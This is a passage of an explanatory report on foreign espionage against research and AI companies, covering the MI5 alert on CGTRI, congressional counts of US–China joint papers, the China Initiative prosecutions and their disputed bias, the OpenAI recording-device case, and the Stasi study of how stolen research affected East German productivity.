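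A single collaboration can involve both open and secret sharing of research. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes Ruopeng Liu, a doctoral student in a Duke University laboratory that built a prototype "invisibility cloak" against microwaves in 2006. He encouraged the laboratory to work with a Chinese one, and the faculty agreed. By 2009 he had published further cloaking research with the Chinese partners. The committee says he also allegedly passed them proprietary research without Duke's knowledge, and that the university lost patents and royalties as a result. Prosecutors never charged him.

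### The institute in MI5's alert

On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), this was the first alert of its kind that MI5 had published independently. MI5 said that CGTRI has "very strong ties" to the MSS and exists mainly to fund academic research that makes the MSS better at spying. More than 100 UK-linked academics had contributed to its projects.

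The projects covered AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object). A spy service has obvious uses for all of these, but they are also normal university subjects, and a paper on hiding messages in pictures may help others detect such messages.

MI5 said many of the academics had acted in good faith because CGTRI's links to the MSS were obscure. Stan's *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (2026) says some may not even have known that CGTRI was paying. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) reported that the academics had contributed "unknowingly", but MI5 said only that many had acted in good faith, so some may have known.

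An academic could easily miss the connection. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and that the source of an overseas partner's money is very hard to trace. A British professor might deal only with a Chinese university and never speak to its funder.

At least some of the funding could be traced. Nine days after the alert, *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence* (Simpson, 2026) reported that a local news site had found three CGTRI-funded papers co-written by a Sheffield professor. A university could presumably have found them too, but before the alert the institute's name would have meant little to anyone who checked.

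Public evidence doesn't establish what the MSS gained. It could have read the published papers for free, but by paying for the work it could influence which questions researchers asked, see results early and get to know the researchers. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, adds that MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence. That is a more serious charge than funding research, and outsiders can't check it. The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

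The alert also changed the academics' legal position. Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something that you know, or reasonably ought to know, is likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service. Wonkhe notes that anyone who works with CGTRI's support can now be expected to know about the MSS. An academic who innocently worked on a project in September could therefore risk prosecution by continuing it in October.

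### Counting joint papers

The House Select Committee on the CCP used published papers to look for American research shared with China's defence institutions. Its staff, with help from outside analysts, searched a database for papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department support and had a Chinese partner. They then looked for the partners' links to China's military, using mainly Chinese-language sources. The committee's *Containment Breach* applied much the same method to the Energy Department, which funds basic science and runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories.

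| | Defense Department | Energy Department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with Chinese partners | About 1,400 | About 4,350 |
| Of these, with defence-linked partners | Over 700 | About 2,200 |
| Grants and contracts | Over 300 | Over 730 |
| Total value | Over $2.5 billion | Over $6 billion |

Some figures vary between versions, but the general picture is the same. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) puts the number of defence-linked papers in the first study at about 800. The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* reports some 700 grants, while the study itself reports over 300.

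The dollar totals are more misleading, because they reflect the full value of the grants rather than the cost of the joint work. A single grant can pay for many papers, most of them with no Chinese author. The Energy Department's total includes contracts for running whole national laboratories. Scientists routinely cite these contracts when they have used a laboratory's equipment.

"Defence-linked" is also a broad label. It covers the PLA, state arms companies, designated defence laboratories and every university that China's defence science agency helps to run. One of these is Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a large general university with its own medical school. The committee considers the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities with especially close military ties, among the riskiest partners. They appear in just over 150 of the Energy Department papers, or about 7% of the defence-linked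 total. The broad label still has some basis, since one materials laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong acknowledges work on at least 88 major defence projects.

The biggest problem is that a joint paper is public. It proves that people worked together, but not whether they shared anything secret, because collaborators also exchange drafts, code and practical advice that never appear in print.

The first case in the Defense Department study is a 2025 paper by researchers in Texas and Arizona and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang, one of the Seven Sons. The paper is about Markov decision processes, a mathematical way of describing a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Much of reinforcement learning is based on them, so they are as relevant to a warehouse robot as to a drone. The committee calls the military use clear, and notes that one US Navy grant supporting the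 paper was for planning the missions of autonomous swarms. The grant indicates what the Navy hoped to get from the research, but it isn't evidence that the Chinese authors learned anything about the Navy's swarms.

NASA had also supported the paper. The committee therefore thinks the collaboration may have broken the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress authorises and the FBI certifies it. If so, the collaboration was illegal even if it involved no secrets.

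The committee has better evidence that China benefited from a different partnership, on advanced materials rather than AI. It lasted 12 years and involved an American professor who had worked on research funded by both departments. Documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering credited the partnership with helping China to "continuously narrow the technology gap with more advanced countries". An institution describing its own successes has reason to exaggerate, but accounts from the receiving side are rare.

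Pentagon official Emil Michael responded to the findings by ordering a damage assessment of selected cases, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. His memo was dated 9 December 2025, three months after the first study. Unlike a count of papers, such an assessment could establish what the Chinese partners learned.

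### Talent programmes

China's talent programmes pay scientists for their time. In July 2017, James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, signed a contract under the best known of them, the Thousand Talents Plan. According to NCSC, the Chinese Academy of Sciences offered him a salary of 600,000 yuan (about $86,000), 4 million yuan for research and 1 million yuan for living costs. In return, he would train students and do research that led to papers in good journals.

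NCSC says that talent programmes reward people for stealing proprietary information, but these terms describe an ordinary research job. Lewis pleaded guilty to defrauding his American employer. He had obtained paid leave to look after his newborn child but spent almost the whole semester in China.

Other Chinese policies come closer to encouraging theft. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites an official circular that encourages Chinese scholars who stay abroad to serve China from there. Some of its suggestions, such as consulting or a part-time post at a Chinese university, can be legal if the scholar's employer agrees. The circular also tells them to file patents in China for discoveries made at foreign institutions. Those discoveries often belong to the institution, so a scholar who followed this advice could be giving away an employer's property.

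Many scientists go home without such a contract. The committee's Energy Department study cites a review that found more than 160 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and later returned to China. Some went on to work on hypersonic weapons and quieter submarines. Only 59 had joined the Thousand Talents Plan or its branch for younger researchers, so banning those two programmes might not have kept the other hundred or so in America. Much of what returning scientists take with them is skill and experience, which an employer can't stop them from taking.

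### Non-traditional collectors

ODNI's "non-traditional collectors", who can include American citizens, help foreign states without receiving tasks, training or payment from an intelligence service. Ji Chaoqun would not count because the MSS recruited him.

ODNI warns that China and Iran may require, pay or pressure their citizens abroad to report on their research, acquire technology or identify important American colleagues. It says Russia and other countries under US sanctions use people from third countries who live in the United States. This tactic makes sense because a Russian buyer is likely to attract attention. But the public evidence for both warnings is thin. The notice gives no Iranian example, and the two buyers of aviation components in its Russian example were themselves Russian.

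The House Select Committee on the CCP says that students sent abroad by the state-run China Scholarship Council must report regularly to a Chinese embassy or consulate, including on their research topics and advisers. Most organisations that fund a student's degree want to know how it is going, but the worry is that Chinese intelligence could use these reports to find laboratories and people worth approaching. Seven American universities told the committee that they had ended or would end their agreements with the council.

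Because a collector can be unwitting, the category covers both a student who finishes a doctorate and takes a job at a Chinese chip company and someone who copies files at night. More evidence would not fix this weakness. A laboratory manager who is told to look out for such people, particularly from countries hostile to the United States, has little to go on except nationality. Some American prosecutions of academics over undisclosed ties have been very controversial for this reason, although NCSC insists that the concern is China's government and not Chinese people.

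### The case for openness

Universities argue that most researchers act in good faith, that violations are rare and that heavy regulation would stifle collaboration. The committee answers that disclosure forms rely on self-reporting, which hardly anyone verifies, and that law enforcement discovers most serious violations. Both sides may be right, because even rare violations would be hard to spot on forms that are seldom checked.

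Stanford's AI Index reported in 2023 that the number of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers had roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. By then they had produced two and a half times as many as the next most productive pair, Britain and China. Growth had slowed to about 2% in 2021.

In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published ResNet, a neural network design in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This made very deep networks much easier to train, and most large language models use the same method. One of the four soon joined Facebook. The other three went to Chinese companies, two of them to Megvii, which the US government later blacklisted over surveillance in Xinjiang. It would have been difficult for the laboratory to give American AI this important method without also training people for the Chinese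 industry.

Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues studied more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers, and found that American and Chinese research had more impact when the two countries collaborated than when either worked without the other. The comparison may overstate the benefit of collaboration, since joint papers have readers in both countries who may cite them, and good researchers find foreign partners more easily.

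Chinese developers also share much of their work freely. In 2024 DeepSeek published a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how each one scores against the group's average. The method needs less computing power because it doesn't require a second model to estimate the expected score. American researchers soon used it in their own models, and American start-ups build products on Chinese models with open weights. The committee complains that China does not reciprocate, and points out that China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers. The complaint is fair for Chinese science in general but less convincing for AI, where leading Chinese groups publish in English and American companies have become much more secretive.

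Two studies provide some evidence on what happens when collaboration falls. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018. They found that scientists who had worked with partners in China became less productive than those whose partners were in other countries, especially after adjusting for the quality of their papers. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that the average quality of papers fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans after the Justice Department launched a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, also in 2018.

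The second result suggests that American partners had been helping Chinese science, so a supporter of restrictions could welcome it. But the first result shows that the restrictions harmed the United States too. Neither study deals with AI in particular, where the balance could be different because so much of the leading work now happens inside companies.

In a joint address with the head of the FBI in 2022, MI5's director-general, Ken McCallum, warned that China wanted to get ahead by building on Western work, but said the aim was not to cut Britain off from China. He added that almost all Chinese students were good for the country.

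## Official warnings, case counts and disputed prosecutions

Officials who call the theft of research a growing threat usually cite figures, such as how many suspicious approaches companies reported or how many spies China employs. These figures measure very different things, and none is a count of stolen AI research.

### What the Pentagon's agency counts

The most detailed official figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees about 13,000 sites cleared for classified work, most of them run by defence contractors. Staff at these sites report contacts that seem suspicious, and DCSA identifies those it believes were foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology. The table draws on DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* for 2018, on HSToday for 2021 and on IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) for the last two years.

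| Fiscal year | Reports of suspicious contacts | Foreign attempts DCSA identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 6,026, under a stricter definition | No separate figure |
| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | "Thousands" |
| 2024 | About 32,000 | More than 2,700 |
| 2025 | More than 22,000 | About 2,900 |

The apparent fourfold rise in suspicious contact reports between 2018 and 2021 is misleading. In 2018 DCSA counted a report only if it judged there was at least an even chance that someone had tried to obtain secrets or compromise an employee. The later totals include every report companies submitted.

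In fiscal 2025, reports fell by almost a third while identified attempts rose slightly, so the share of reports that DCSA identified as attempts rose from about 8% to 13%. Companies may have stopped sending in trivial reports or become worse at noticing approaches, or there may have been fewer approaches. DCSA is not well placed to find out. It carries out less than 40% of its required inspections, and its IT system can't easily identify trends, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

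In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal commercial secrets. The security company FireEye counted 60 break-ins by Chinese state-backed groups in early 2013, but fewer than ten by mid-2016. This fall is also hard to interpret. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report by the Washington think tank ITIF that calls the agreement naive, quotes the researcher Adam Segal's warning that the hackers may simply have become stealthier.

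DCSA officials use looser figures than the agency's reports do. Its director, David Cattler, said in 2025 that 3,000 to 4,000 of the previous year's reports were serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). In Air University's *Agency protects DoD classified work from adversaries*, another official speaks of 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports a year and says that the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, which would be about 730 a year. But many investigations end without an arrest.

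The 2,900 attempts are not thefts either. In DCSA's (2026) breakdown for the previous year, the most common method was sending a résumé to a cleared company, at 28%. If that is a share of the 2,700 attempts, about 760 of them were job applications. A foreign engineer who applies to a missile company may be working for an intelligence service or may just want a job, and DCSA usually has to judge which from the application. Another 21% involved approaches to experts, such as offers of paid consulting.

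DCSA traced 43% of incidents to East Asia and the Pacific as a whole, not to China alone. The technologies most in demand included aeronautic systems and software, a broad category that could include AI. The count covers only cleared sites, so it leaves out most of what happens at AI companies and would not include, for example, 16 million questions put to Claude through false accounts.

### The warning of November 2026

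In November 2026 US officials were warning that China had mobilised government agencies, private companies and ordinary citizens to steal AI and chip technology. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) summarised the warning, mostly from Wall Street Journal reporting, and included a European intelligence agency's estimate that the MSS, the Ministry of Public Security and the PLA's intelligence department have about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. The Ministry of Public Security runs China's police, so an unknown share of these people do domestic work and play no part in stealing foreign research.

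The Korea Daily article must also be wrong in reporting an FBI estimate that Chinese state-backed hackers outnumber America's entire cybersecurity workforce by at least 50 to one. That workforce has more than a million people, so China would need over 50 million hackers. The figure probably comes from testimony to Congress by Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, who said that China's hackers would outnumber *the FBI's own* cyber staff by at least 50 to one.

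The idea of total mobilisation has some basis in Chinese law. ITIF points to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work, so a Chinese AI company would find it hard to refuse a request from the MSS. But the law doesn't show how often the MSS makes such requests, and the article's most detailed example is about two men recruited to find sources in the US Navy.

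### The New York Times investigation

On 2 December 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of spying on AI companies, based on court records and more than 20 interviews with company staff, security specialists and people who used to work in law enforcement. According to IANS, the newspaper found that foreign spies were targeting the leading companies more often and more aggressively, and that the threat came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China.

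The most vivid account came from an engineer in Google's AI division, who spoke anonymously. He said a woman had approached him at a gym in New York earlier in the year. She told him she came from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and told Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account, which makes it more likely that the meeting happened as he described. But the only evidence that she was a spy is the judgement of Google's security team, whose reasons are not public, and she could have worked for a government, a competitor or no one.

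A member of that team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romantic or sexual interest to get information, had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate at one company, with no starting figure. Better training could explain part of the rise, since people who have just been taught to recognise honey traps will probably report more strangers. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) had reported in October that OpenAI and others were giving staff such training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice to employees in 2026, including not to drink alone in hotel bars. Some companies had discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad.

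Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from such stories. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) treats the charges against Igor D'iu, the Russian accused of following a defence company's employees, as part of a new secret war. *How Hollywood, Langley and The New York Times Turned an AI Bubble* (Isackson, 2026) argues that business, intelligence agencies and the media deceive so routinely that ordinary readers can hardly tell fact from fiction. Durns relies heavily on accusations that no court has tested, but Isackson's general distrust is no better a guide, since it would apply equally to a true story.

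The finding about competitors and Gulf states deserves more attention. Companies and officials tend to suspect China first when a stranger asks an engineer about work, and if they are often wrong, counts of "Chinese" approaches will be too high. The newspaper also reported that the Trump administration had disbanded a strike force against technology theft. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American research.

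### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the executives' conference room. The company thinks somebody installed it about two days earlier. Executives regularly discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments there.

On 9 October agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Kanchwala (2026) sets out the allegations in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. Security cameras showed him near the executive meeting room on several dates, and he had used a workplace tool to ask where the leadership sat. Someone had used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a "continuous audio recorder". On 5 October he allegedly went into the room and seemed to look behind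 the television. The same day, security staff found a bag containing his wallet and a second, similar recorder. Lacsina reports in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* that OpenAI told the FBI and dismissed him.

The suggestion of a Saudi connection came later. Prosecutors say he was in contact with members of the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country. They also say a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia in October (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). Prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

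Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and his lawyer wrote in a court filing that they had acknowledged finding no new evidence of either. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in late November, and a hearing on the prosecutors' attempt to revoke the bond was due on 3 December. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files found on his computer.

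If the allegations about the recorder are true, he went to some trouble to hear what executives said in private. He could have wanted the information for a government, a competitor, his own career or a bet on the company's future. The tickets are the most suggestive evidence of a state link, but the Saudi royal family has thousands of members, and a well-connected Saudi engineer might know officials socially. There is a precedent in the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a San Francisco jury convicted in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, though he had supplied information about users, not research.

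### Jensen Huang and Megaspeed

In early November 2026, three US House committee chairmen described Alice Huang, an executive at the company Megaspeed, as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. Press reports said she had had a relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned that month, but Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, when its board said his return posed no risk to national security, according to NPR.

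The chairmen's phrase "publicly reported" means that they were repeating the press rather than adding a second source. In November, The Korea Daily noted a CNN report that US intelligence agencies were divided over whether she was a formal operative or an ordinary citizen whom the state had co-opted. If she was co-opted, she would be closer to one of ODNI's "non-traditional collectors" than to a spy.

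Jensen Huang told House committee leaders in a written statement on 1 December that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy, and China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". According to Newsweek, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. No court has found that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. The related claims mostly concern Nvidia chips reaching China despite export controls. Smuggling chips would help Chinese AI developers, but it is not theft of research data.

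### The China Initiative

Prosecutions seem to offer firmer numbers than warnings, since every case has a name and an outcome. The largest set comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage and ended in February 2022. The department never published a complete list of cases, so reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled one from court records and press releases.

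By December 2021 they had found 77 cases. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or grants, and prosecutors had dropped or lost a number of these. About a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. This figure can't be read as an ordinary conviction rate, because some defendants were still awaiting trial and others were hackers in China who are unlikely to appear in an American court.

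The failed prosecution of Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was one of the two that most damaged the programme's reputation. Agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for an Energy Department grant. They dropped the case a year later, after department officials told them that the application had not required him to disclose those affiliations.

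Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, with defrauding NASA by concealing his work for a university in Beijing. The case depended on the Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's cooperation with China. At the trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted to using false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September the judge acquitted Hu on every count because the evidence was not enough to show that he intended to defraud NASA. Agents had first suspected Hu of spying and watched him for nearly two years, but prosecutors never charged him with it.

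Neither man was accused of passing on anyone's research, so it would be a mistake to count either case as Chinese espionage, even if both men had been convicted.

### Do prosecutors treat Chinese defendants differently?

About 88% of the defendants MIT Technology Review identified were of Chinese heritage. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because a programme aimed at China would have mostly Chinese defendants even if prosecutors were fair. A better test is to look at everyone charged under the Economic Espionage Act, including people accused of stealing for American companies.

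The legal scholar Andrew Kim studied 187 defendants charged in espionage and trade-secret cases between 1997 and 2015, inferring their ethnicity from their names. People with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants before 2009 and 52% afterwards. Prosecutors failed to prove any serious crime against 21% of the defendants with Chinese names, compared with 11% of those with Western names. Among those convicted of espionage or trade-secret theft, the average sentence was 25 months for defendants with Chinese names and 11 months for those with Western names.

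Kim argues that if prosecutors require equally strong evidence before charging anyone, roughly the same share of cases should fail in each group. If cases against Chinese defendants fail twice as often, prosecutors are probably charging those defendants on weaker evidence.

The failure rates could differ even under a single standard, if one group had more cases that barely met it. Secrets taken to China might produce such cases, because the witnesses and records are abroad. The sample is also small. A gap of ten percentage points among 187 defendants, of whom at most about half had Chinese names, amounts to fewer than a dozen people.

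Federal guidelines recommend longer sentences when a secret leaves the country or benefits a foreign government, so some of the sentencing gap may reflect what the defendants did rather than who they were. Separating the two would require comparing sentences for similar thefts.

The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, published an update by Kim in 2021 that covered 276 defendants. He found that the Justice Department had issued press releases about 80% of those with Asian names and 51% of those with Western names. Anyone who measures the threat by counting press releases would therefore overstate the share of defendants with Asian names, even if the prosecutions themselves were fair.

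In its December summary of the New York Times investigation, IANS still cited Ding's conviction for economic espionage, more than three months after the judge had overturned it.

### Scientists who leave

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Yu Xie and colleagues published the results in 2023. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

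Frightened scientists were probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the percentages may be too high for the profession as a whole. Scientists who think about leaving may also stay, so Xie and colleagues tracked departures using the institutions that authors listed on their papers. They found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent who left American institutions for ones abroad rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and that an increasing share went to China.

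The rise began well before the China Initiative, when Chinese universities were already offering better salaries and laboratories. It accelerated after 2018, though the pandemic makes the last two years harder to interpret. The programme probably contributed, but these data can't show by how much. Any scientists it drove to China would have taken with them the skills that prosecutors wanted to keep in America.

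### The cases that held up

Defenders of the Initiative can point to thefts that prosecutors proved. Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, had access to several companies' formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans. The formulas had cost about $120 million to develop. According to ITIF, she photographed documents on her screen to get round Coca-Cola's security, then took a job at a chemical company partly to steal more. She and her Chinese partner received millions of dollars in Chinese grants for a company that would use the technology. In April 2021 a jury convicted her of economic espionage.

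In an older case, prosecutors had even clearer evidence of intent than they had from the months when Ding was taking Google's files. Yu Long, who worked on jet engines at United Technologies, applied to the Thousand Talents Plan in 2013 and said he wanted to "help China to mature its own aircraft engines". Agents arrested him the next year after he tried to fly to China with documents about the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets, knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign state or a body linked to one.

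These cases don't support ITIF's claim that we can assume any expertise or technology provided to a Chinese entity will support China's ability to counter the United States militarily. On that assumption, a professor's unpaid advisory post in Beijing looks like a security threat. Agents came to pursue Chen and Hu through similar reasoning.

Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, said when he ended the China Initiative that he had found no sign that bias had driven its cases, but that grouping them under the name of one country had created a harmful perception of bias. He said the threat from the Chinese government was real and that prosecutors would keep bringing espionage cases. Olsen was defending his own department, but proven thefts for the benefit of the Chinese state support his claim about the threat, although there are far fewer of them than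 the number of cases announced under the Initiative would suggest. In September 2024 the House voted to create a similar programme, but the bill died in the Senate.

### China's accusations against the United States

China makes similar accusations. In September 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence. They said the attackers had used 41 types of hacking tool and taken technical data about the university's network.

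The investigators' evidence resembled what Western companies publish. Nearly all the activity took place during US east-coast working hours, with none at weekends or on American public holidays. Sixteen of the tools matched NSA programs that the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2016 and 2017, which other hackers could also use after the leak. The investigators said another 23 were 97% similar to leaked ones. That suggests someone with access to the original code, but outsiders would need the samples to check the similarity.

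In October 2025 the MSS made a similar accusation about the National Time Service Center, also in Xi'an, which keeps China's standard time. Power grids, financial markets and satellite navigation depend on accurate time. The MSS said the NSA stole data from employees' phones in 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. It said the agency then used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers and, from August 2023, deployed 42 hacking tools against its network. The American embassy did not address the specific claims and called China the most active cyber threat to the United States.

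Both accusations are plausible. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, and he told a Hong Kong newspaper that it had also hacked Tsinghua University. American officials acknowledge spying for national security but say they don't steal secrets to help companies. Under that distinction, a university that designs military drones would be a permitted target. Chinese officials have little reason to accept a distinction that suits a country whose companies are usually ahead. If the accusations are true, they show that the United States spied on Chinese research institutions, but not that it passed the results to American industry.

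### Spying between Russia and China

China also spies on its partner Russia. In May 2022 the security company Check Point reported that Chinese hackers had sent malicious emails to at least two research institutes belonging to Rostec, Russia's state-owned arms group. In June 2025 the New York Times published details of an internal planning document in which the FSB called China "the enemy" and warned that Chinese intelligence was trying to recruit Russian scientists and obtain military technology. Several Western intelligence services considered the document authentic, though they had an interest in publicising a quarrel between Russia and China.

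In August 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, reported that a Chinese postgraduate had been arrested in Moscow on suspicion of spying. It also reported that espionage and treason cases in Russian courts had risen sharply since the start of the war in Ukraine. The arrest is consistent with the worries in the FSB document, but it is weaker evidence of actual spying than it would have been before the war, because Russian investigators now bring such charges much more readily.

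Russian prosecutions of scientists are also disputed, on grounds similar to those in the Chen and Hu cases. In 2024 a court sentenced Alexander Shiplyuk, the head of a Siberian institute that studies hypersonic flight, to 15 years for treason. Reuters had reported that investigators suspected him of handing over secrets at a conference in China, and that he insisted the material was freely available online. The trial was closed, and Russian courts acquit well under 1% of defendants, so the verdict is very weak evidence of his guilt.

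## Estimates of how much stolen research helps the thief

Case counts and verdicts give some idea of how often people take research for a foreign state, but not of how much the state gains. Measuring the gain usually requires the thief's own records, which spy agencies don't publish. East Germany is an exception, because its foreign intelligence service catalogued what its informants sent home, and the catalogue survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

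### East Germany, 1970 to 1989

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the catalogue to estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. An earlier draft of the paper (2017) sets out the method.

The catalogue lists 189,725 items that informants in the West sent to the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, between 1968 and 1989. Each entry has a date, a source and keywords. The economists sorted the 2,000 most common keywords by industry, which let them assign 151,627 items to at least one of 16 industries. About two-thirds of these items concerned computers and electronics. They measured productivity as total factor productivity, or how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

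They then estimated an equation of this form:

change in the gap over the next three years = −0.049 × (items received over the past three years ÷ output) + other factors

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, and output is in millions of euros. The other factors include patents, the initial gap, and anything that affected one industry throughout the period or all industries in a given year. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points.

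A simple correlation could mislead. If West German companies invented more in some years, the gap with East Germany would widen and the spies would find more to send, which would hide some of the benefit. If the Stasi sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, the benefit would look too large. Glitz and Meyersson therefore ran a test that used only variation from informants who were already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have placed with later plans in mind. Another test used the drop in reports when productive informants stopped reporting, presumably often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both tests gave larger effects than the main estimate, and the second effect was more than twice as large. The reports did not narrow the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never received them.

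The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2017 draft put it at about 6%, another version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) at 9.5%, and the published article at 13.3%, though they used slightly different measures. The estimated annual benefit also rose, from €4.6 billion in the draft to roughly €10 billion in *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the final article. Even the lower sum is hundreds of times the service's reported operating budget. But East Germany remained far behind, with productivity that the draft implies was about 35% of West Germany's in 1989. Applying the published effect to that figure suggests it would have been about 30% without the spying.

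Most of the benefit came from very few reports. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it graded "very valuable". In the draft, each of these had about 70 times the effect of an average item, although items with low grades seemed to help more than those graded "valuable". The volume of a theft, such as the 31.5 terabytes that prosecutors say Iranian hackers took from universities, is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps the thief.

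The spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. By the draft's figures, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen items was associated with a drop in patenting equal to about half the East German average. The drop may exaggerate the decline in research, because engineers who copy a Western design have nothing new to patent. Still, state companies sent the Stasi lists of technology they wanted, and being able to order competitors' results gave managers less reason to fund their own research.

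The East German findings partly apply to AI. East Germany was under a Western embargo on advanced technology, as China is for chips. Stolen research helped most in industries already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could understand it, and Chinese AI companies are only months behind American ones. But East Germany had few legal ways to learn from the West, while a Chinese company can read American papers and download open models, so stolen material is more likely to duplicate something it already has. The study also measured gains over three years, and most of today's AI models will be obsolete in that time.

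### Skill that nobody writes down

In the East German record, electronics is the least encouraging industry for anyone hoping to steal AI. Despite some 100,000 stolen items, West Germany's lead in productivity grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989, although the draft estimates that it would have reached 562% without the spying. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered manufacturing information and a chip in 1988. East Germany built prototypes but never managed to mass-produce the chip.

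The usual explanation for such failures is that the thief lacks tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something and can't fully put into words. In a piece for the defence website War on the Rocks, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The Soviet Union had this problem too. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), its acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

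Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but China, when they wrote, was struggling to match American fighter jets even with cyber espionage. They reject the idea that a country starting from behind has an advantage because it can copy the leader cheaply.

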